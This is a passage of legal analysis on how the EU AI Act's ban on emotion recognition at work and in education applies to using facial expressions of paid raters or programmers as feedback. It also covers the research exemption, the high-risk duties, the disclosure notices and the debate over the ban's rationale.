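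The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains how the Commission interprets the ban. "Workplace" covers hiring and any physical or virtual place where people work. A coding assistant that reads programmers' faces on the job would probably be illegal, and filming paid raters to infer what they feel might be too. Detecting a smile is allowed, but using it to infer an emotion is not. Calling the result a "preference score" may not help, because the Act's examples of emotions include satisfaction and amusement, and the Commission treats attitudes as emotions here. The ban does not cover inferring emotions from written text, so written reactions are easier to use at work.

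Research and development before a product's release are exempt, except for testing in real-world conditions, according to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). This should allow early tests in a laboratory. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company using a finished expression classifier on its own raters.

Outside work and education, companies may use emotion recognition, but the Act classes it as high-risk. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed most of the duties for such systems until 2 December 2027. Since 2 August 2026, companies have also had to tell people when emotion recognition is being used on them. The notice doesn't have to explain the system's purpose, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*.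 Data-protection law applies separately. In 2022, Hungary's regulator used it to order Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in its voice recordings.

Passing all seven tests would not make facial feedback legal in an office or a school, because the Act's ban on emotion recognition at work and in education has no exception for accurate systems. Some commentators think the ban relies too heavily on the science being weak, and could lose its justification if the technology improved. *Teaching without emotions* disagrees, arguing that the Act treats reading people's inner states as intrusive wherever they can't easily refuse.
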